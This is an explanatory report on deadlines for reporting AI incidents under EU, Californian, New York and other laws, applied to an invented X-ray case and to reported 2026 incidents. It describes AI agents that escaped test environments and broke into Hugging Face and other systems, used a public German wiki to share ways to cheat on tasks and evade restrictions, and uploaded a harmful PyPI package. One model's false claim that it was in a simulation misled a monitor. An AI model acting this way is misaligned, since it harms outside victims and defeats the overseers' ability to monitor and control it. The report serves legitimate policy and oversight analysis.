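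In practice, though, Article 73 does not yet require anyone to report. It binds providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the delayed Section 1. The amended Article 111(2) also seems to rule out a current duty to report, even if a provider can arguably work out its status today from the uses and products listed in the annexes. If a high-risk system reached the market before the relevant Chapter III date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly from that date on. Every high-risk system now on the market falls into this group. A provider whose hiring system breaches equality law in December 2026 therefore owes no report under Article 73.

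For some systems the exemption will last much longer than the delay. According to a recital, it also covers later units of the same type and model, so a company can keep selling an unchanged system after 2028 without coming under the Act. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. In the X-ray case, the hospital replaced its scanners but the company did not change its system, so even a failure that harmed patients would not have ended the exemption. How long the exemption lasts in practice will depend largely on whether authorities treat routine model updates as significant design changes.

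The delay also affects reports from customers to providers. Article 26 requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Because Article 26 is in Section 3, deployers don't have this duty under the AI Act until the later dates.

The amendments make two smaller changes to reporting:

- Some reports will go to the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, with the same time limits. This applies to high-risk systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, with exceptions that include medical devices and critical infrastructure. It also applies to high-risk systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine.
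- AI in machinery leaves the direct scope of Article 73. The Commission must write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Providers are also still waiting for guidance that Article 73 required the Commission to issue by 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), an announcement of 26 September, opened a consultation on draft guidance and a reporting template. Latham & Watkins expected the final guidance to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The postponement has made the guidance less urgent.

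The draft would help with slow failures. According to the law firm Hunton, it lists misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour among its examples of an incident or malfunction. On that reading, the fall in the X-ray system's detection rate would be a malfunction, and nobody would need to show that any single miss was abnormal. The provider would still have to connect the malfunction to one of the harms in Article 3(49) before it became a serious incident.

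### General-purpose models

The AI Act has a separate duty for the most advanced general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The duty covers models with "systemic risk", and the Act presumes a model has this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty has applied since August 2025, and the July amendments did not postpone it.

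Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers to track, document and report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay", but does not set a number of days. Providers report to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities.

The numbers come from the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can sign to show how they comply. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code gives signatories these limits for a first report:

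- 2 days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), whether by an outsider or by the model itself
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights

The Code allows for exceptional circumstances. A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to require a report. The period starts on the day the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be well after it learns of the incident. If a developer read about a cyberattack in the news in March and discovered in May that the attacker had used its model, the five days would start in May.

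The first report covers the harm, the chain of events and the company's response. It must also give the incident's start and end dates, or the best approximation. From these dates, the regulator can estimate the detection latency fairly well, because a report that arrives on time shows roughly when the company became aware of its model's involvement. The GDPR does not require a breach notification to include these dates.

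Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. It must send a final report, including a root cause analysis, within 60 days of the resolution. The Code counts an incident as resolved once the company has adopted measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and reduce the related risks. The company therefore has some control over when the 60 days begin, but it must keep sending updates until then.

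If several similar incidents happen within the reporting period, a signatory can cover them in the reports on the first one. Near misses do not require their own reports, but a report on a serious incident must mention any related pattern of near misses that monitoring has found.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI revealed on 21 July that agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were behind it. Whether OpenAI would have met the Code's five-day limit depends on when it knew that its models were involved, which these dates don't show.

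OpenAI also told the AI Office about the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that similar ones in future may not be. One reason for doubt is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear how it applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. A provider would have a stronger claim to the exemption if every model involved were unreleased, which would be odd because the victim's losses don't depend on whether the attacking model has been released.

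Anthropic found the fourth case of break-ins by its models in August, about seven months after it happened. If the Code's five-day limit applied, it would have started in August at the earliest, and a report sent five days later would have been on time.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked both companies how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and how the companies have changed their safety practices in response. The first question suggests that the Commission did not regard the companies' earlier disclosures as a complete count.

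### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

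The ordinary limit matches the EU's 15 days, but far fewer events qualify. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means the kind of risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
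- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Only the last of these, a model deceiving its developer, requires no actual harm. It is also the hardest to find, because a developer who has been successfully deceived has little reason to look. Deadlines that run from discovery are therefore weakest for this kind of failure.

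The break-in at Hugging Face probably fell outside the definition. It caused no known injury or damage on a catastrophic scale, and the deception category would apply only if the models had tried to evade OpenAI's controls in the way the law describes. Arnold and Llerena treat the break-in as evidence that the United States needs better requirements for sharing information.

A report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident and the reasons it qualifies. Smaller developers have the same duty to report as large ones, but the penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

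New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with the legislature that brought it closer to California's law. It uses the same threshold as California, 10^26 operations, and places its main duties on developers with revenue above $500 million. Developers must report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or of facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened. They will send the reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

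From January, a developer covered by both laws will in effect have three days to report any incident that is reportable under both. The X-ray system is far too small for either law to have applied to it.

### How many AI rules set a number

Most rules on reporting AI incidents have no numerical deadline at all. Schwab and colleagues looked for reporting duties relevant to general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China. They found 27 provisions that impose or recommend some form of serious incident reporting, and only six of them set a defined period:

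- two sets of guidelines from India's cybersecurity agency, at six hours each
- a Brazilian resolution on generative AI in the courts, at 72 hours
- Article 73 of the AI Act
- the new provision that sends some Article 73 reports to the AI Office
- the EU's Code of Practice

The others use words such as "promptly" or "immediately", leave the period to future rules or another regime, or don't mention timing. Nineteen of the 27 state no consequence for failing to report. Only the Brazilian resolution and the two AI Act provisions have both a period and a consequence.

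Of the six, only the Brazilian resolution is both binding and already in effect, and it covers only the courts. The two AI Act provisions share one schedule, and neither can require a report until the high-risk rules begin to apply. India's limits are in guidelines, and the Code is voluntary.

A stated period makes a breach easier to prove and gives staff a date to work to. This matters most in the ordinary case, where the delay is a few weeks and the company has an excuse for each week. Schwab and colleagues go further and argue that a duty without a stated period has no point at which anyone can breach it. That is too strong, because a company that learned of a death and waited six months to report it would plainly have failed to act "without undue delay".

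The survey also found no binding duty to report near misses. The closest is a voluntary guideline for South Korean financial firms, which calls for an immediate report when an AI incident that could become a systemic risk has occurred or may occur. No instrument requires anyone to combine reports from different providers, so the same fault in several companies' models could be treated as unrelated cases.

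### The deadlines compared

None of the periods below starts at the onset of a failure.

| Event | Trigger | First report | Later reports | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data breach | Controller's awareness | 72 hours (96 proposed) | Missing details, in phases | GDPR, Article 33 |
| Data breach at a processor | Processor's awareness | To the controller, without undue delay | None specified | GDPR, Article 33 |
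| Significant incident in an essential or important organisation | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month after that notification | NIS2, Article 23 |
| Major computer incident in a financial firm | Classification as major | 4 hours, and normally within 24 hours of awareness | Within 72 hours of the first report, then within a month | DORA and its technical standards |
| Actively exploited vulnerability in a product | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then 14 days after a fix is available | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
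| Severe security incident in a product | Awareness | 24 hours | 72 hours, then a month after that notice | Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 |
| Material cybersecurity incident in a listed company | Finding that it is material | Four business days | Amendment with missing facts | SEC rule |
| Substantial cyber incident in critical infrastructure | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, once a final rule applies | Updates | CIRCIA |
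| Ransom payment | Payment | 24 hours, once a final rule applies | Updates | CIRCIA |
| Suspected crime threatening life or safety | Awareness of the information | Promptly | None | DSA, Article 18 |
| Serious incident with a medical device, EU | Awareness | 15 days; 10 for death or unanticipated serious deterioration; 2 for a public health threat | Complete report, no fixed date | Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 |
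| Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction of a device, US | Manufacturer's awareness | 30 calendar days | New information within 30 calendar days | 21 CFR 803.50 and 803.56 |
| Device event that needs urgent remedial action, US | Awareness of the need | 5 working days | New information within 30 calendar days | 21 CFR 803.53 and 803.56 |
| Device-related death or serious injury in a hospital, US | Hospital's awareness | 10 working days | Annual summary | 21 CFR 803.30 and 803.33 |
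| Serious incident with a high-risk AI system | Causal link established or reasonably likely; outer limit from awareness | Immediately, and within 15 days | Complete report, no fixed date | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
| Death linked to a high-risk AI system | Causal link established or suspected; outer limit from awareness | Immediately, and within 10 days | Complete report, no fixed date | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
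| Widespread infringement or critical infrastructure disruption | Awareness | Immediately, and within 2 days | Complete report, no fixed date | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
| Serious incident with a systemic-risk model | Not specified | Without undue delay | None specified | EU AI Act, Article 55(1)(c) |
| The same, for Code signatories | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | Every four weeks, then within 60 days of resolution | Code of Practice, Measure 9.3 (European Commission) |
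| Critical safety incident with a frontier model, California | Discovery | 15 days | Optional amendment | SB 53 |
| The same, with imminent risk of death or serious injury | Discovery of the risk | 24 hours | None specified | SB 53 |
| Safety incident with a frontier model, New York | Knowledge or reasonable belief | 72 hours, from 1 January 2027 | No fixed schedule | RAISE Act |
| Adverse event with generative AI in Brazilian courts | Not compared | 72 hours | Not compared | Schwab and colleagues |
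| AI-related cyber incident, India | Not compared | 6 hours | Not compared | Schwab and colleagues |

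## What it means to become aware of a failure

The X-ray company in the invented case could give three dates for becoming aware of its failure. Its analyst saw the drop on 1 December, its engineers found the cause on 8 December, and its lawyers concluded on 11 December that a patient had suffered serious harm. With a 10-day limit, the report was due on 11, 18 or 21 December, depending on which date counted. The company sent it on 15 December, which was late only if the limit ran from the first date.

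### Four triggers

Reporting laws use four main triggers. The last column of this table applies each trigger to the X-ray case, although most of these laws would not cover it.

| Trigger | Example of the legal wording | Start of the clock in the X-ray case |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion | "as soon as it suspects" a causal link (AI Act, Article 73, for deaths) | 1 December |
| Reasonable certainty | "a reasonable degree of certainty" (EDPB guidelines on the GDPR) | About 8 December |
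| Formal determination | "determined by the registrant to be material" (SEC rule) | 11 December |
| Constructive knowledge | "by exercising reasonable diligence would have been known" (HIPAA, the American health privacy law) | Possibly early July |

Suspicion is the earliest trigger that depends on what an organisation actually thinks. The AI Act uses it for deaths, and Article 18 of the DSA uses it for crimes that threaten life. CIRCIA and New York's RAISE Act require a reasonable belief, which is slightly more demanding because it must be based on facts. Under a suspicion trigger, an organisation gains little by investigating slowly, because it can't wait until the investigation ends to report. It gains more by being careless, because suspicion arises only when someone connects a signal with a possible harm, and a help desk that files every complaint as an isolated case may never do that.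 If nobody writes the suspicion down, a regulator will also struggle to prove when it arose.

The main drawback of reporting on suspicion is false alarms. Suppose the X-ray company supplies 50 hospitals, and at each one the system normally flags 40 collapsed lungs a quarter. By chance alone, a hospital would have 28 or fewer flags about 3% of the time, so the company would see one or two drops of that size every quarter even if nothing were wrong. It could report them all, or wait for the next quarter's figures to be more certain.

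The GDPR doesn't define awareness, but the EDPB does in its Guidelines 9/2022. A controller is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data. After a first warning, it may investigate for a short period, during which the EDPB does not regard it as aware. In one of the guidelines' examples, a company loses a USB key holding unencrypted data. It may never find out whether anyone has read the data, but it is aware as soon as it realises that the key is gone. In another, someone tells a company about an email that impersonates it and contains accurate personal details. The company becomes aware when it investigates and finds an intrusion.

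The guidelines don't specify how many hours a short investigation may take. A slow organisation can therefore describe weeks of work as preliminary, and may get away with it if the evidence was ambiguous. Evidence that an AI system has lost accuracy is much more ambiguous than evidence that a USB key is missing.

The SEC's deadline and DORA's four-hour deadline both start at a formal determination, which lets the organisation choose when the clock starts. A company can put off the meeting at which it would decide, or may never hold it through carelessness. When the SEC adopted its rule, it gave the example of a board committee that deliberately defers its meeting beyond the time its members normally need to convene, and called that an unreasonable delay. DORA's outer limit of 24 hours is firmer, but it starts at awareness, so banks still have to work out what awareness means. The advantage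 of using a formal determination is that it usually leaves a dated document as evidence.

Constructive knowledge is what the law treats an organisation as knowing because it would have found out by taking reasonable care. Under HIPAA, a hospital or health insurer discovers a breach on the first day it knows of the breach, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The rules define reasonable diligence as the business care and prudence expected of someone trying to comply with the law in similar circumstances. The hospital or insurer must notify the people affected no later than 60 days after discovering the breach.

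US consumer product rules, in 16 CFR Part 1115, are similar. A company must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about a possibly dangerous defect within 24 hours of obtaining reportable information. It may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. The Commission treats the company as knowing whatever it would have learned by using "due care to ascertain the truth of complaints". A toy manufacturer that files away six unread letters about the same broken clip therefore can't claim it didn't know. But this standard mostly helps once a complaint has reached the company. The X-ray company received none, because the June complaint stayed at the hospital.

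A constructive knowledge trigger starts the reporting period when a careful organisation would have known of the failure, so in principle an organisation gains nothing by being careless. But the organisation can't simply calculate its deadline, because someone has to decide afterwards when a careful one would have known, and hindsight makes that date look earlier than it would have seemed at the time. The X-ray company's date depends on how often a careful supplier would compare each hospital's figures. If it would compare them quarterly, the reporting period began in early July, but if yearly, 1 December was soon enough. The AI Act's reporting articles don't expressly use this trigger, and whether they should depends partly on whether anyone can say what careful monitoring of an AI system involves.

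### Whose knowledge counts

The first person to notice a failure is seldom the person who files reports. If the reporting period starts only when the filer learns of the failure, a company can be slow to pass the information along and still meet every deadline.

The FDA's definition of "become aware", in 21 CFR 803.3, depends on the person's job. For an ordinary 30-day report, a device manufacturer is aware when any of its employees has information that reasonably suggests a reportable event. For the five-day report on urgent remedial action, the information must normally reach an employee who manages or supervises regulatory, scientific or technical staff, or whose duties include collecting and reporting adverse events. In the X-ray case, the analyst's knowledge on 1 December would start the 30 days, but the five days might not start until a supervisor learned of the failure.

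A hospital is aware of a failure when its medical personnel are aware of it, including doctors formally affiliated with the hospital but not on its payroll. The radiologist's knowledge in June would therefore count as the hospital's, regardless of what the help desk did with the complaint.

The consumer product rules take a middle position. The employee who receives the information must be someone the company could reasonably expect to appreciate its significance. The Commission then ordinarily allows up to five working days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. HIPAA is broader and counts the knowledge of any member of the organisation's workforce or any of its agents, except the person who committed the breach.

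These definitions don't deal well with information that only a machine has handled. Anthropic's records had contained evidence of its models' fourth break-in since January, but nobody at the company found it until August. Under the FDA's wording, it would be hard to say that an employee had acquired the information before August. Under a constructive knowledge rule, the date of awareness would depend on whether a careful developer would have searched those records sooner. An unopened automated alert raises the same question more sharply, because the company built the monitor to learn of such events.

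Contractors and sister companies cause further delay, and the best-known European decision on awareness involves both. In December 2020 Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter €450,000 over its handling of a bug in the Android app that made some users' protected tweets public when they changed the email address on their account. The controller was Twitter's Irish company, and the processor was its American parent.

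| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 December 2018 | An outsider reports the bug through a programme that contractors run for Twitter |
| 29 December | Contractors assess the report and pass it to the American parent |
| 2 January 2019 | The parent's security staff review it and refer it to the legal team |
| 3 January | The lawyers decide to treat it as an incident |
| 4 January | Staff start the incident procedure but fail to add the data protection officer |
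| 7 January | The Irish company learns of the breach |
| 8 January | The Irish company notifies the Commission |

The Irish company argued that it became aware on 7 January, which would have put its notice well within 72 hours. The Commission held that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest, so the 72 hours had ended on 6 January. It reasoned that a controller has to make sure its processor passes on news of a breach promptly, and can't benefit if that process breaks down.

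That is close to constructive knowledge, although the GDPR doesn't use the term. It also goes further than a plain reading of the EDPB's guidelines, under which a controller is aware once its processor has told it. But the Commission was cautious about the date, counting from 3 January, when the parent's own lawyers recognised a possible breach, rather than from when the contractors first heard of the bug. The Commission also found that Twitter had not documented the breach well enough for a regulator to check whether it had reported on time. If companies did not have to keep good records of who knew what, they could choose their own date of awareness.

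The dispute was about a period of four days. The bug had been in the app since November 2014, more than four years before anyone reported it, but that delay did not count toward the 72 hours.

### The provider and the deployer

Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the ordinary 15-day limit runs from the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" learns of the incident. This could mean that the deployer's knowledge starts the provider's 15-day period, or that it matters only when the deployer has to file the report itself.

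Suppose an employer establishes on 2 March 2028 that a hiring system has unlawfully marked down older applicants, but doesn't tell the provider until 20 May. If the deadline runs from the employer's discovery, the provider's report is due on 17 March, two months before the provider hears of the problem. If it runs from the day the provider is told, the report is due on 4 June.

The second reading seems better. *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* (Hennis, 2026) explains that Article 73 applies directly to a deployer that can't reach the provider, which gives the words "where applicable" an obvious use. The first reading would punish a provider for a customer's silence, which it can discourage by contract but not prevent. The weakness of the second reading is that the employer's delay has no effect on the provider's deadline, so the only remedy is to enforce the employer's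 own duty under Article 26 to pass on the news immediately.

According to DLA Piper's summary, the Commission's draft guidance covers both harm that would not have happened without the AI system and indirect harm that is a secondary effect. Indirect harm is often visible only to the deployer or the person harmed. A provider may see that its system gave someone a low score but never learn that an employer relied on the score and unlawfully rejected that person.

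### The triggers applied to the Hugging Face break-in

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a good test of the triggers because OpenAI later published a detailed chronology of it in a technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal OpenAI team sees agents with internet access they are not allowed to have |
| 27 June | Staff investigate a security alert and advise that the test need not stop |
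| 5 July | Responders find that agents have compromised an internal service, and take it offline |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected its own data |
| 19 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity in its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to the breach and informs Hugging Face |
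| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its models' role |

Hugging Face had by then found and stopped the intrusion on its own, according to the Californian broadcaster KQED.

This is OpenAI's own account of what it knew, and outsiders have not been able to check all of it. OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate, but they could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The groups also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had investigated the problem or responded to it.

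The EU's Code of Practice allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The dates below apply that limit to each of the four triggers, counting from the day after the trigger.

| Trigger | Start | Five days expire |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicion of a serious breach | 19 July | 24 July |
| Reasonable certainty that OpenAI's models were involved | 20 July | 25 July |
| Formal determination, if the company made it by the day it went public | 21 July | 26 July |
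| Constructive knowledge, if a careful company would have made the link when it contacted Hugging Face | 17 July | 22 July |
| Constructive knowledge, on the earliest possible date | 11 July | 16 July |

The first three triggers differ by only two days because OpenAI moved quickly after noticing the activity on 19 July. A slower company could have widened the gap. If it had taken 18 days after making the link to reach a formal decision, as in the earlier SEC example, the five-day period would have expired on 12 August.

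The 19 July date is debatable. OpenAI states in its report that nothing connected that day's alert with Hugging Face at the time, so it suspected a problem inside its own systems. If the law requires a suspicion about the actual victim, the clock starts on 20 July. The Code's trigger, awareness of the model's involvement, also points to 20 July and a deadline of 25 July. OpenAI did inform the AI Office, and Foo reported on 31 July in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that the two were in talks, but that doesn't establish when the AI Office first received a report.

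Constructive knowledge produces the widest range of dates. By 17 July OpenAI knew that Hugging Face had been breached, and OpenAI's staff had spent weeks dealing with agents that had reached the internet or compromised an internal service. A regulator could argue that a careful company would have checked its own agents that day. OpenAI could reply that it had no particular reason to suspect its own agents, since Hugging Face has many users. The earliest date, 11 July, would require a developer to notice a break-in on the day it began, which seems too strict even for a company that monitors its tests closely.

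None of these clocks can start before 11 July. They start only once the company is aware of a harm, and Hugging Face had suffered none on 26 May, 27 June or 5 July. Better communication inside OpenAI would not have changed that. The compromise of the internal service was arguably a serious breach in its own right, which would have started a separate five-day clock on 5 July, but a report on it would have covered only OpenAI's systems.

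A duty to report near misses within five days would have set very different deadlines. Reports on the three early signals would have been due on 31 May, 2 July and 10 July. The last of these dates is a day before the agents began to compromise Hugging Face, and the first is almost six weeks before.

That may overstate how effective near-miss reporting would have been. The staff who investigated the alert on 27 June thought the test could continue, and an official reading a short notice about it might well have agreed. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, two days after finding the compromised service. But Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes that some of them could have prompted an earlier response. If the company had been required to explain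 them to an outsider, someone might at least have considered them together.

The early dates also depend on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI's report states that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the significance of what the agents were doing. If any employee's knowledge is enough, the deadline for reporting a near miss starts running around 26 May. If the employee must be able to appreciate the significance, as under the American consumer product rules, 5 July is easier to defend as the start date. If only the responsible leaders' knowledge counts, there might have been no near-miss report before the break-in.

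### Whether the break-in was reportable

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required any report, because the break-in happened during testing. Herbosch thinks it did. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treats the question as open for models that escape a test environment. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act very clearly doesn't cover development and testing, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes the Euronews article. He thinks it would be a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service.

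By contrast, a Commission official speaking anonymously told Euronews that the Commission will not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official said this had happened with Hugging Face, and Euronews noted that the incident affected customers in the EU.

The Commission has also taken the broader position that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies throughout a model's life, from the start of its main training run until its retirement, as it told Soares (2026) in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not settled how far the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation built around placing things on the market. Both sides could cite OpenAI's chronology.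 It attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which was on sale, also took part.

The official's view seems the most workable for reporting because it exempts contained experiments but still covers harm to outsiders. Under this view, however, the reporting period can't start until a model has escaped and done something that matters in the EU, so the signals of May and June would still go unreported.

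The Commission may not need to settle this through the reporting duty. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or January. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Such a case would concern what the companies did before the break-ins, so the date of any report might matter very little.

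California gave a clearer answer when Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office said the law isn't meant to require reports of every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A different trigger for the reporting deadline would have made no difference, because in the state's view there had been no critical safety incident to discover. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

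### The German wiki

Another OpenAI incident bears more directly on awareness, because people inside the company reportedly knew about it for weeks. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on 4 September in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a publicly editable German site for programmers, as a message board. They made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks and get round the company's restrictions.

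The site's moderator was already deleting pages in June, and outside researchers recognised the pattern in late August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks before the story appeared, but kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Others said that people inside the company, including legal advisers, had resisted a wider investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI's AI agents hijacked a German wiki* that the company's public statement did not say what it had known or when.

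On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, did not say when the report arrived, according to Reuters' *OpenAI has sent EU incident report on hijacked German website, Commission says*.

Outsiders cannot tell whether the report was prompt without that date and the date OpenAI learned of the incident. If the Code's 15-day limit applied and OpenAI filed on 7 September, the report was on time only if the company became aware on or after 23 August. The phrase "weeks" before 4 September suggests that it became aware earlier than that. But OpenAI may have filed earlier too, before Reuters published anything.

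A deadline may not have applied at all. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) compares the incident with the AI Act's definition of a serious incident and finds no clear match. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running, and messages on a largely dormant wiki fall well short of serious harm to property. Hennis, who writes for a training company, notes that under the Code a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it easier to file in a doubtful case.

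That analysis is persuasive on the published facts, but a company can't be sure an event is harmless until someone has investigated it. Agents that were sharing ways to evade restrictions might have done damage elsewhere. A trigger based on suspicion would arguably have required OpenAI to consider that possibility as soon as its staff found the messages, while one based on certainty would have let it wait.

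Hennis also points out that the Code lists watching public forums among the methods a developer may use to monitor its models after release. Under a constructive knowledge rule, a regulator could ask whether a careful developer would have found the wiki in June, when its moderator did. The answer isn't obvious, because the Code doesn't require signatories to use that method, and even a (careful) developer that used it could have missed one neglected wiki among many.

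OpenAI treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and followed its usual response plan, but it treated the wiki incident as misalignment, meaning that a model had failed to follow human intentions. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports this distinction and OpenAI's promise to publish standards for disclosing such cases. A security team's procedures normally include lawyers and deadlines, whereas a research team that finds odd behaviour may simply study it. Under a rule like the FDA's, which counts any employee's knowledge, the reporting deadline would start to run when anyone on either team learned of a reportable incident.

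## How long AI failures go unnoticed

The X-ray company in the invented case took 273 days to find its failure. For real failures, published delays range from three days to several years. They cover only failures that somebody eventually found, so they can't show how long a typical failure lasts.

Individual cases can prove that long delays happen, but not how common they are. Suppose ten failures begin on 1 January 2026, and companies find five of them after one month and the other five after two years. A researcher who collects cases in December 2026 sees only the first five and calculates an average delay of one month, although the true average is twelve and a half months. Publicity raises the calculated average, because the news often covers a fault that lasted a year but rarely one that staff fixed within the hour.

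These are the main dated cases from AI developers and testers. Where the source gives only a month, the delay is a range.

| Failure | Began | Found | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biological-weapons filters don't run on contractors' conversations | May 2025 | April 2026 | About 11 months | The company discovered it |
| An Anthropic model breaks into an outside system | January 2026 | August 2026 | 182 to 242 days | Staff were gathering records for outside investigators |
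| The earliest of Anthropic's three other break-ins | April 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 85 to 114 days | The company searched old records after a rival's disclosure |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 July 2026 | 20 July 2026 | 9 days | OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems |
| Models act against real targets in a British government test | 25 to 28 July 2026 | By 4 August 2026 | At most 10 days | The institute running the test reported it |

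### Anthropic's search of its own records

The best evidence on AI agents comes from Anthropic's look-back, a search of past records for failures that people missed at the time. Anthropic published how many records it searched. Most companies learn of a failure from a complaint or a breakdown rather than by searching for it.

Anthropic began the search on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. By the next day it had found the three break-ins described earlier, which took place over six runs, the earliest from April. It then notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the company that had built the tests. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

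During one of the incidents, a model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package in less than an hour, but nobody traced it back to the model at the time, so Anthropic didn't learn that its own model was the source until July.

The first search also missed an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) explains that the company wanted to disclose quickly and had an AI agent look for the relevant records. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found these runs in August while assembling records for METR, the research group that was to investigate independently. The runs included a January break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

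A person reviewing the record of that run might have noticed that the model tried to abandon the task eight times. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, a flaw in the test prevented it from quitting, and the session ended only when the model had used up its computing budget. An alert for repeated attempts to quit could have drawn someone's attention in January, even if nobody had suspected a break-in.

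Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to cybersecurity. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million records, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity.

That result is reassuring, but it depends on how well Claude can recognise such incidents. Anthropic also tested whether its routine monitoring, which uses a Claude model to read records after the fact, would have caught the three incidents from the first search. It would probably have missed the one involving PyPI, where it flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. The model had written repeatedly that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated that as true. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning from the record, the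 monitor flagged about half of the actions. The reviewer in the large search did find the PyPI incident again, but it could have made the same mistake elsewhere, so the records might still contain an incident with a more persuasive false explanation.

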